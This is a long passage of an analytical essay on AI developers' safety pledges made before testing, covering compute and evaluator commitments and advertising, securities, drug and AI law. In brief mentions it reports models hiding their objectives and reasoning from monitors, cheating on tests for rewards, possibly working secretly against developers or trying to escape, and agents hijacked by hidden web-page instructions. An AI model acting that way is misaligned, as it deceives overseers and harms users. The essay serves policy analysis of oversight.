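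Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests and had never given it anything close to the promised 20 per cent.

Altman responded that August by writing that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". He presented this as what OpenAI had said the year before, but the original promise was a share of the computing resources OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and it was for one research problem. Altman's version has no cut-off date, so the amount might grow with the company, but OpenAI could count any safety work towards it, perhaps including filters for its everyday products.

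The original wording was also less generous than it sounded. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023, it owed the research 20 units over four years, an average of five a year. If the company used 100 units in the first year and 400 in the fourth, the research's share would fall from 5 per cent to 1.25 per cent. On a literal reading, OpenAI could have supplied all 20 units in the last year, so nobody could prove a breach before July 2027.

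OpenAI has not published records that would show whether it kept either version of the promise. If *Fortune*'s sources were right, anyone who joined the team because of the promise got much less than they had reason to expect. OpenAI could have supplied the computing power but had other uses for it.

### Early access and late reports

In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. His government opened its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, later that year. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had followed through a year after Sunak's announcement. OpenAI had shared models after launching them, but it was unclear whether it had shared any before launch.

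It's hard to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. "Early" access suggests access before release, but a company could give "priority" access after a launch by letting the institute use the model before other researchers. Both words also come from Sunak's summary of what the companies had agreed to.

Neither side had the means to carry out the pledge when it was made. The institute had to hire specialists and agree with each company on how to handle unreleased models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in April 2024 that pre-release testing was "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement". By December 2024, about 18 months after the pledge, the institute and its American counterpart had tested new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

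Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a *model card*, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, called this an apparent violation of three promises. Google had agreed with the White House to publish such reports for major public releases more powerful than anything before them. It had accepted similar terms in a G7 code and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

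Google said it had tested the model before releasing it and that a model card was "forthcoming". It published a short one on 16 April, about three weeks after the launch. In its defence, Google said the release had been experimental and that it had planned to publish the card once the model was generally available.

The White House pledge gives Google some support, since the passage Nolan and Kahn quote sets no deadline. But people were already using the model, whatever Google called the release, and a report published in week four doesn't help someone who has to decide in week one whether to rely on the model. OpenAI had also published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch.

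The Seoul text was looser still. Companies could withhold details that would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. They also promised to explain "how, if at all," outsiders were involved in assessing risks, so a company that used no outside testers could comply by saying so. Google didn't answer when asked whether British or American government testers had examined the model, so it may have broken even this promise.

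### Promises that the speaker can rewrite

Anthropic can make a stronger defence than Google. Its 2023 policy allowed the company to amend it with its board's approval, so dropping the promise to pause was within its own rules. Still, people who chose Anthropic because of that promise have reason to complain.

The Seoul commitments make Anthropic's position more awkward. Anthropic and the other signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds, and they made no exception for competition. But each company set its own thresholds, so a company could avoid a breach by raising them.

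*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) defended making promises that companies expect to revise. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic soon afterwards, compared such promises to the first version of a software product, released with known faults and improved as the company learns. He argued that research thorough enough to justify firm rules could take decades, and that dangerous models might arrive first. He suggested that critics worry less about lack of rigour and more about how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the questions it has left open.

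His argument works well for the change to the safety levels, which Anthropic tried to define in advance and replaced after finding that the categories worked badly. It works less well for the security standard that Anthropic relaxed eight days before first applying it. By then the company had learned more about security, but it had also learned that the old standard would hinder a particular release, and outsiders can't tell which prompted the change. They would have less reason for suspicion if Anthropic had made the change when no model was awaiting release.

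The comparison with software also holds only if companies tell people that a promise is a first version. Karnofsky noted that companies did mark their frameworks as early or exploratory. But Anthropic had also used the word "commit", which a reader could fairly take to mean more than a plan the company might revise.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, with the attack on Hugging Face still in the news, Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access much like an employee's. Altman promised to match this at OpenAI. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic acknowledged there was no settled practice for the evaluators' access, reporting and funding.

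Anthropic had its first such team in place 33 days later. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both developers were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more flexible. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues.

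OpenAI took 65 days. In October it fired three employees who had worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it would announce contracts within weeks.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations. Apollo Research sent six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire would examine the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce would spend six weeks reviewing the company's tests for behaviour such as deception, according to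 its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four pilots at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Internal systems | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors can use | What each agreed task requires, without the internal messaging system |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo may talk freely only to approved employees |
| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
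| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | For Transluce, publishing results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Anthropic has come close to doing what it said it would, at least with METR, but its other arrangements are weaker. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture, the first evaluator Anthropic named, already runs a joint business group with the company. Anthropic will also pay Accenture, even though a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

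OpenAI has so far delivered much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the scope was very narrow and that no assessor could read employees' internal messages to one another. Tomek Korbak, one of the three fired employees, called Altman's pledge "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its safety rules.

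OpenAI replied that nobody has set standards for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a longer assessment in early 2027 that will cover how test results affect release decisions. Altman had set no date for full access, so if OpenAI grants it next year, it will still have fulfilled his pledge, though late.

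But OpenAI may be judging itself by an easier promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the pilots support its commitments under the White House accord of 29 September. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that the companies that signed the accord promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The four pilots probably satisfy that. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier and much stronger pledge.

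Even with generous access, the evaluators would be short of means, because the same few organisations are working for both developers and the methods are immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about how a model will behave in other settings. Money may be less of a problem for some evaluators than it was, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The September pledges came later, so they did not prompt this funding.

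### Did promising help to build the means?

An optimist would say that promising more than it can do forces a company to learn how, as NASA did after Kennedy's speech. The best example is Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards. In September 2023 the company had neither the filters nor the security it would need, and by May 2025 it had enough of both to use when its test results became worrying. By Anthropic's own account, its policy forced its teams to get them ready. The company also had commercial reasons to build good filters, but a written rule that blocks a release gives staff a strong argument for hiring security engineers.

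The White House scores are weaker evidence than they seem that signing a pledge leads companies to build what they lack. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body of large developers, averaged 74.4 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7 per cent. If signing were enough, the gap should be smaller. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earliest signatories were already working in ways that fitted the commitments, and a single round of scores can't show whether any company improved.

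Whether developers got the means to keep their pledges seems to have depended on who controlled those means. Anthropic could write filters and give METR desks on its own authority, but it could not make governments help protect its weights or make its rivals pause. OpenAI controlled its computing power, but the superalignment team had to compete for it with the rest of the company, and a public promise apparently wasn't enough to secure it.

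Companies tend to revise these pledges when keeping them is about to become inconvenient. Anthropic relaxed its security standard days before applying it, and OpenAI narrowed its assessors' access when it had to write the contracts. A pessimist would say that companies gain trust by making such pledges and use it up by revising them. However, these examples are the ones that journalists and critics noticed, and a company that quietly keeps a promise gets little coverage.

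Some evidence suggests that trust in developers' promises is running out. Nolan wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which it had once counted as its closest ally. That community is small and buys few subscriptions, and investors pushed Anthropic's shares up on the same day. But the community includes many of the people who can build or assess safeguards. Leike's team lost its leader, and Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. If such people stop believing a developer's promises, the developer will find it harder to hire the staff it needs to keep future ones.

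## What does the law require of claims made before the evidence exists?

A developer that breaks a public promise can lose the trust of its staff and customers, and it may also have broken the law. Sometimes making the promise before having the evidence is itself illegal. How much evidence the developer needed depends on which law applies, which depends largely on whom it was addressing.

| Area of law | What a company needs before it makes the claim | Whom the law mainly protects |
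|---|---|---|
| Advertising (US) | Evidence that gives it a reasonable basis | Buyers |
| Securities (US) | For a forecast, specific warnings or an honest belief | Investors |
| Drugs (US) | The regulator's approval of the drug for that use | Patients |
| AI (California) | For a claim about catastrophic risk, truth or at least reasonable good faith | The public |

### Evidence before the advertisement

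The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising in the United States, requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for a claim before they publish it. Under the FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims*, an objective product claim is unlawful unless the advertiser has competent and reliable evidence for it when making it. Later results don't excuse the advertiser, even if they show that the claim was true.

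The evidence a developer needs depends on what it claims. FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that an advertiser needs at least the level of evidence it says it has, so a developer that writes "tests show our filter stops 95 per cent of attacks" must have tests that show this. For claims about safety features, the FTC wants scientific evidence.

DoNotPay, an American company, advertised its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay settled without admitting fault. It paid $193,000, agreed to warn past subscribers about the service's limits, and can no longer claim that the chatbot performs like a lawyer unless it has evidence.

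The rule is much weaker against statements about the future. The claim that a model "finishes nine tasks in ten" is objective, but evidence could contradict little in a developer's statement that it aims to build an automated researcher by 2028. The FTC could still call that statement deceptive if the developer had no such aim, but it would have to find out what the developer's managers intended.

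Some critics think the rule is already too strict. *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, cites advertisements that told shoppers about the health effects of cereals. It argues that the information would have done little harm if wrong and enormous good if right, and that rival brands began competing to tell shoppers more. This argument is persuasive for a chatbot that translates menus, but less so for one that can empty a bank account, where a false claim could do far more harm than one about cereal.

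### Tesla's self-driving names

California's case against Tesla shows how the law treats a claim that a buyer could take as either a description or a prediction. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses car makers and dealers. According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla had advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" since May 2021. It also said the system was designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla's cars could not drive themselves when it made these claims, and they still couldn't in December 2025.

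Tesla could argue that "designed to" and "capability" described what the cars might do one day. It also argued that the regulator had approved the names by taking no action against them for years, and that the accusations violated its right to free speech (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations*, 2023). An administrative judge rejected Tesla's case after a five-day hearing in 2025. The ruling placed Tesla in a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026). Advertisers can't rely on customers to work out whether a name describes what a product does now or what it might do later.

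The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. In December 2025 the California DMV accepted her findings but softened the penalty, giving Tesla 60 days to stop using "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for a month. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On 17 February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had complied and would keep both licences (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

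Still wanting to clear its name, Tesla asked a Los Angeles court to throw out the order, Konnath (2026) reported a week later in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*. No ruling had been reported by the start of December 2026.

Customers have had less success than the regulator. Tesla once charged as much as $15,000 for Full Self-Driving, but suing a large company can easily cost more than that, so customers need to sue together. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that on 16 October an appeals court overturned an order allowing Californian owners to do so. The owners have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

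The biggest weakness in the Tesla case was delay. More than four and a half years passed between the first advertisements in the case and the decision, and Tesla sold cars under both names for much of that time. An AI developer may replace its model several times in that period, so people may have stopped using a model by the time a regulator proves that a claim about it lacked evidence.

### Warnings instead of evidence

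Securities law is less strict about forecasts, because investors want to hear what managers expect. In 1995 Congress created a *safe harbour*, a protection from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements such as sales forecasts and product plans. A company is protected if it labels the statement as forward-looking and adds "meaningful" warnings about what could go wrong. It is also protected if the person suing can't prove that the speaker knew the statement was false.

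Suppose a listed developer writes, "We expect to release our next model in March, but outside testers have not yet examined it and may find faults that take months to repair." This warning would probably protect the developer if the model came out in June. A generic one, such as "Actual results may vary," probably would not. Several appeals courts have treated an adequate warning as sufficient on its own, so it may protect even a forecast that the executives privately doubted. A company making a forecast to investors can often rely on a candid account of what might go wrong, whereas an advertiser needs evidence for its claim.

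The safe harbour doesn't cover claims about the present, such as "our filters have passed every test". A warning also doesn't help much if it describes something that has already happened as a possibility. In 2021 an appeals court revived a lawsuit against Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google had discovered a flaw that exposed users' private data, but Alphabet kept warning investors in its reports that such flaws might occur.

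The protection also doesn't apply when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, brings the case. Delphia, an investment adviser, said between 2019 and 2023 that it used machine learning on its clients' data, such as their spending, to choose investments. In 2021 it admitted to SEC examiners that it had not done this and promised to correct its statements, but it went on making similar ones. In March 2024 it paid a $225,000 penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. A warning about the future would not have made Delphia's claim true, because it had described an ambition as something it was already doing.

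### Anthropic before and after its listing

The safe harbour also excludes initial public offerings, in which a company first sells its shares to the public. Buyers then have no trading history and few earlier reports to compare with the company's own account.

For several months the law also limited how Anthropic could talk about its shares. When Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft prospectus, it used a rule that permits a short notice with basic facts. It gave no price or number of shares, and said that the offering would depend on market conditions and that it wasn't offering anything for sale. These limits keep a company from promoting its shares publicly before investors have a document they can check.

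Anthropic then had to be careful about the prospectus, because a company can owe investors damages for a seriously misleading statement there even if it made an honest mistake. The law gives opinions more latitude. The Supreme Court decided in 2015 that an opinion isn't misleading just because it proves wrong, but it may be if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion. If a developer wrote "we believe our safeguards are adequate" without having tested them, investors could argue that it should have disclosed that it hadn't.

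In its IPO filing, Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It said it could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate or that it would correctly identify which capabilities to restrict. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also warned that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that it might discover some abilities only after release, and then have to withdraw or retrain the model.

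Risk warnings are weak evidence of what a company expects, because its lawyers have every reason to list whatever might go wrong. Still, Anthropic's 93 pages of them far exceed the 38 that Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts in the prospectus of SpaceX, which also develops AI. Some of Anthropic's warnings are also too specific to be routine. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic said its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". In an amended prospectus, Anthropic disclosed about $895.4 billion of committed spending and warned that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic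 IPO*.

Since listing on 19 November, Anthropic has been able to use the safe harbour for new forecasts. Amodei's statement on 30 November that pre-training would begin in January is a forecast, and he gave a reason why it might slip. If a shareholder sued over it, Anthropic could claim the protection, though the shareholder might argue that a statement made 11 days after the listing was still connected with the offering. Anthropic could not claim the protection for Amodei's admission that the company's misuse filters weren't yet good enough, because it described the present.

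Now that Anthropic is publicly listed, shareholders could also sue if it falsely claimed to have finished a safety test and its shares fell when the truth came out. Someone harmed by the untested model would have no claim under securities law unless they also owned shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus contains little about risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus for the public. The prospectus's risk warnings may also reduce Anthropic's risk of being sued without making its models safer.

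### Silence until approval

Drug companies face the strictest of these rules. Under American regulations (21 CFR 312.7), a company testing a new drug may not promote it as safe or effective for the use under study until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, even if the company is right that the drug works. It generally can't sell the drug before approval either.

The rule protects patients who might give up a proven treatment for an unproven one. It also protects the trial, since people who have heard that a drug works may refuse to join a study in which half of them get a placebo. Early promotion can therefore prevent a company from collecting the evidence that would support its claims.

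In February 2022 the FDA sent a warning letter to CytoDyn, an American company, over a video in which its chief executive had promoted an unapproved drug, leronlimab, as a treatment for covid-19. He had also made promises about the drug as a treatment for HIV. Prosecutors said CytoDyn had sent the FDA an application it knew to be incomplete so that it could tell investors it had filed one. In December 2024 a jury convicted the chief executive of fraud.

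Because of the rule, a dying patient might not hear about a promising drug until it is approved, which can be years after the first good results. The regulation reduces this problem by allowing scientists to share their findings, including through newspapers. But that exception also weakens the rule, because an enthusiastic press release about a trial can look much like an advertisement.

It would be hard to apply the same rule to AI. A drug has a defined use, and the FDA decides when the evidence for that use is good enough. A language model has thousands of uses, developers keep changing it, and no American agency has to approve it. A narrower rule might work. It would bar developers from advertising a model as safe for a particular use, such as managing a customer's bank account, until outside testers had examined that use. Developers could still publish their research, but customers would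 wait longer for some useful products.

### Laws written for AI

California has come closest to making safety pledges legally binding. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following the framework or about catastrophic risks from their models. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The ban excuses statements that a developer made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

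This allows for honest mistakes, but the law also leaves out many false claims and broken promises. It doesn't cover a false claim that a model handles invoices reliably, because that has nothing to do with catastrophe, or a missed release date, because that doesn't violate a framework. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic could therefore still have dropped its promise to pause.

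That month the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work by itself for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous. The allegation doesn't establish a violation, but the dispute shows how much compliance can depend on a framework's wording. A developer that writes its own rules has an advantage in arguing about what they mean.

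The penalties are also small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $16.96 billion. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and a similar ban on false statements, with fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

The European Union can impose much larger fines, but its AI Act covers what developers do and tell regulators more than what they announce. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving it misleading information. For Anthropic, 3 per cent of a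 year's revenue at its third-quarter rate would be about $2 billion. A developer that misled only the public would be liable only if it had broken some other rule, such as Europe's consumer law.

The United States had no comparable federal law at the start of December 2026. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two bills that members of Congress outlined on 19 November. The revised FRONTIER Act would set a national minimum standard and add a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. Other members previewed the second bill, the SAFE AI Act. Hashim et al. thought the chances of a federal law within a few months looked poor, though far from zero.

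### Why rivals rarely win

A competitor harmed by an early announcement seldom wins an antitrust case. In the United States, the competitor generally has to prove that the company had monopoly power or was dangerously close to getting it, that the announcement was knowingly false or misleading, and that it harmed competition as a whole. A developer that hasn't finished testing doesn't know whether it will meet its announced release date. Monopoly power would also be hard to show because several developers sell comparable models. Courts have another reason to be cautious, because buyers benefit from honest early news and might get less of it if rivals could easily sue.

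The US government sued IBM in 1969, partly for allegedly announcing computers too early, and dropped the case 13 years later. The software company Caldera accused Microsoft of announcing a version of its operating system early to keep customers from buying a rival one. Microsoft already dominated the market, and a judge allowed the claim to go to trial. The companies settled in January 2000, before the trial.

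### Would companies promise less?

A cautious lawyer will advise a company not to make a safety pledge if breaking it can lead to a fine. Suppose a pledge is worth 6 to a developer in trust and recruits, and the penalty for breaking it is 40. The developer will make the pledge only if it thinks the chance of breaking it is below 15 per cent, because 40 × 0.15 = 6. With no penalty, it would make the pledge however likely it was to break it.

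In this example, the penalty deters only the developers least likely to keep their word from making promises, which is mostly a benefit. People who would have relied on those promises are better off knowing that they can't. But in 2023 Anthropic could hardly have been 85 per cent sure of meeting its standards for more dangerous models, and it says its policy led its teams to build the filters it later needed. A penalty might have prevented that promise and delayed the filters.

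Companies could also keep making pledges but word them so vaguely that nobody could prove a breach. This happened to some extent with online privacy. In the late 1990s, when most American websites didn't have to make privacy promises, the FTC began treating broken ones as deceptive. Companies learned to write policies that promised little. In 2004 California began requiring commercial websites that collect personal information to post a privacy policy, so saying nothing was no longer a way for them to avoid the risk of breaking a promise. Many privacy policies are still long and vague.

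SB 53 similarly requires large developers to publish a framework, so the threat of a fine can't make them drop it, but could still lead them to weaken it. Anthropic removed its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect, which fits the objection. But Anthropic gave other reasons, and both it and OpenAI had already weakened some of their commitments in 2025, before the law applied. The White House pledges carried no penalty, and companies could show compliance with only about half of what they promised.

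So the objection is stronger against fines for voluntary pledges than against fines for breaking rules that every large developer must follow. A legislature that wants strong commitments would have to set their minimum content itself. California may try this in 2027. According to Hashim and his colleagues, a report the governor commissioned proposed independent monitors in AI laboratories and emergency shutdown orders, and the governor-elect said he would start working with the legislature in January to carry out the report's recommendations.

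## Should AI developers commit before evaluation, and in what form?

American law punishes some false promises but leaves developers largely free to decide when to announce a model and how to word the announcement. Before it finishes testing a model, a developer can say nothing, make a firm promise, or make a promise that depends on stated conditions.

### Three positions

A developer that says nothing until testing is over often loses only a few weeks, and can then make the same announcement with evidence behind it. If the results are bad, it can delay the model without breaking a promise, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. No customer will have turned down another supplier because of a release date the developer had no grounds to give. Holden Karnofsky made a milder version of this case in 2023 on his blog, Cold Takes, arguing that AI companies should avoid unnecessary hype and acceleration.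 He thought hype gave the public a skewed picture of what was coming, though he didn't consider the question clear-cut.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks developers' safety practices at AI Lab Watch, argued in May 2024 that a developer planning a good action should usually announce it and then show that it is following through. The announcement makes the developer more likely to act, earns it credit and encourages other developers to do the same. Amodei says that when candidates join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon take more interest in the practice. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but it is plausible in a field where good researchers can choose their employer. Early notice also helps outsiders prepare. A bank that knows computer-operating agents are coming can train its fraud staff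 before criminals start using the agents.

Stein-Perlman was writing about good actions such as safety measures, so his argument gives little support to early release dates.

He also recommended conditional commitments. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on what a developer should do if a particular warning sign appears. At the time, no developer had pledged, for example, to stop deploying a model that had demonstrably tried to escape. A developer that thinks an escape attempt very unlikely should expect this pledge to restrict it very little. Brahimi's panel used similar reasoning when it asked the Security Council to leave resolutions in draft until governments had pledged troops. Conditional commitments let outsiders prepare and leave the developer free to act on its test results, provided it says beforehand which results would make it stop.

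### What silence hides

On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some of these people wanted the companies to stop training new models. They feared that models were learning to cheat on tests for rewards and increasingly hiding their reasoning from the people monitoring them.

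A company that never promised to release a model breaks no promise by keeping it internal, but the model can still harm outsiders. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* notes that Axios linked unreleased models to the attack on Hugging Face, which began during a test. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Outsiders can't tell whether the worried employees are right because, as Inc. Russia points out, the companies keep the details of unreleased models secret. Members of Congress still reacted to the report. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* quotes Senator Brian Schatz as calling it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until next year, while Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear from the employees directly. California's SB 53 requires large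 developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public doesn't see them. Anonymous employees are a poor substitute for a published account, because they may be the most alarmed people in the company and outsiders can't ask them for their data.

People can't learn much about unreleased models from the products on sale. *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) describes a research run at Anthropic in which an unreleased model produced 31 million tokens in about 36 hours. Parekh estimates that someone using a $200-a-month subscription to its limit would get about 3 million in that time. He thinks this is partly why insiders are much more frightened than ordinary users, who won't have anything like that computing power for years.

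Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues more broadly against silence in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He says secrecy would make it more likely that people lose control of AGI and that a few people use it to gain too much power. He once worried that announcing milestones would make rivals hurry, but now thinks they will go about as fast as they can regardless, and that China's government will find out anyway. The last point is less convincing for American competitors, which have no spy agencies and may learn a good deal from an announcement.

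The dangers of silence justify telling people that a model exists and what it can do, but not promising it to anyone. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff were making heavy use of an unreleased "Model 2", which was noticeably better at many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's report: "We do not currently have plans to release this model externally." Anthropic thus gave outsiders some information about the model's abilities without giving customers a release date to plan around.

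### Five ways to word one promise

Suppose a developer wants to say in January, "Our new agent will be available to everyone in March." The agent can operate a customer's computer, and the main danger is that criminals will hijack the agent with instructions hidden in a web page. The developer hasn't finished testing for this. It could reword the promise in any of the following ways.

| Form | Rewritten promise | What a reader could check later |
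|---|---|---|
| Readiness gate | "We will name a release date only after our agent passes the hijacking test we describe today." | Whether the results came out before the date, and whether the developer changed the test |
| Conditional date | "Our agent will be available to everyone on 15 March if outside testers make 300 attempts to hijack it by 1 March and none succeeds. We will publish the result on 3 March." | How many attempts the testers made, how many succeeded, and what the developer then did |
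| Range with a stated probability | "We think there is a 70 per cent chance that our agent will be available to everyone between 1 March and 31 May." | Whether the agent came out in those months and, after many such forecasts, how often the developer was right |
| Promise of process | "Two outside teams will test the final version for 20 working days, and we will publish their reports before release." | The dates, the version tested and the reports |
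| Outside confirmation | "Our agent will be available to everyone once the testing laboratory we name here confirms that it meets this published standard." | Who confirmed it, for which version and against which standard |

The original promise let readers check only whether the agent came out in March, not whether it was ready. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies specify each commitment's goal and the evidence that would show they had met it. They also suggest that companies report what they did, for example six months after making a commitment. For a March release, the report would have to come much sooner, ideally before anyone uses the agent.

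A **readiness gate** sets no date, so the developer can respond to a bad result as if it had announced nothing. But the bank can't plan around a date either, so it may sign with a rival that offers one. The developer can also cheat by choosing an easy test or by changing the test when the agent is about to fail. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before first applying it. Greenblatt, in *ryan greenblatt's shortform*, called its justification dubious, though he thought other companies' security commitments were worse. Publishing the test in January lets readers notice such changes, though it doesn't prevent them. The developer should publish the method and the pass mark, but the testers should keep the attacks secret, or the developer's engineers could train the agent to resist only those attacks.

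With a **conditional date**, the bank knows when to expect the agent and what might delay it. If an attack succeeds, the developer keeps its promise by waiting. The number of attempts matters because an agent that falls for 2 per cent of attacks has a 36 per cent chance of resisting 50 attempts (0.98 to the 50th power) but only a 0.2 per cent chance of resisting 300. A developer that wanted an easy pass could therefore ask for 50 attempts, or for 300 weak ones. It could also use its own opinion as the condition instead of a number. Anthropic's January date for pre-training, for example, will slip if the company isn't satisfied with its progress. Stating a condition takes no extra time, so a developer in a race loses little by it unless the agent fails and a rival's sales staff learn the reason for the delay.

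A developer could promise a bank that an agent will launch within a range of dates, and state the probability, such as 70 per cent. This tells the bank how sure the developer is, much as NASA's 70 per cent rule does for its missions. One forecast is very little evidence of whether the developer's probabilities are accurate. If they are, about 14 out of 20 forecasts made at 70 per cent should come true, and the chance of eight or fewer doing so is only about 0.5 per cent. But at four big launches a year, collecting that evidence would take five years. A developer can also make its forecast vague by giving a very wide range, or make it come true by releasing an agent that isn't ready, so the promise needs a separate safety condition. Stating a probability takes no time away from testing, but a developer that admits to 70 per cent may lose customers to one that promises March without a probability.

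The developer can safely make a **promise of process** in January because it controls the testing, whatever the testers find. Keeping it takes about four weeks, two-thirds of the delay that Amodei called very substantial for Anthropic. But the developer could carry out every step, publish two terrible reports and still release the agent the next day.

Exceptions can also weaken a promise to follow a process. According to Scripps News, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post by a programmer, objects that alignment, security and safety work is exempt and that Anthropic decides what counts as such work. The exemption makes sense because it lets safety research continue during the wait. But much research could serve both safety and the development of future models, and outsiders can't see how Anthropic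 classifies it.

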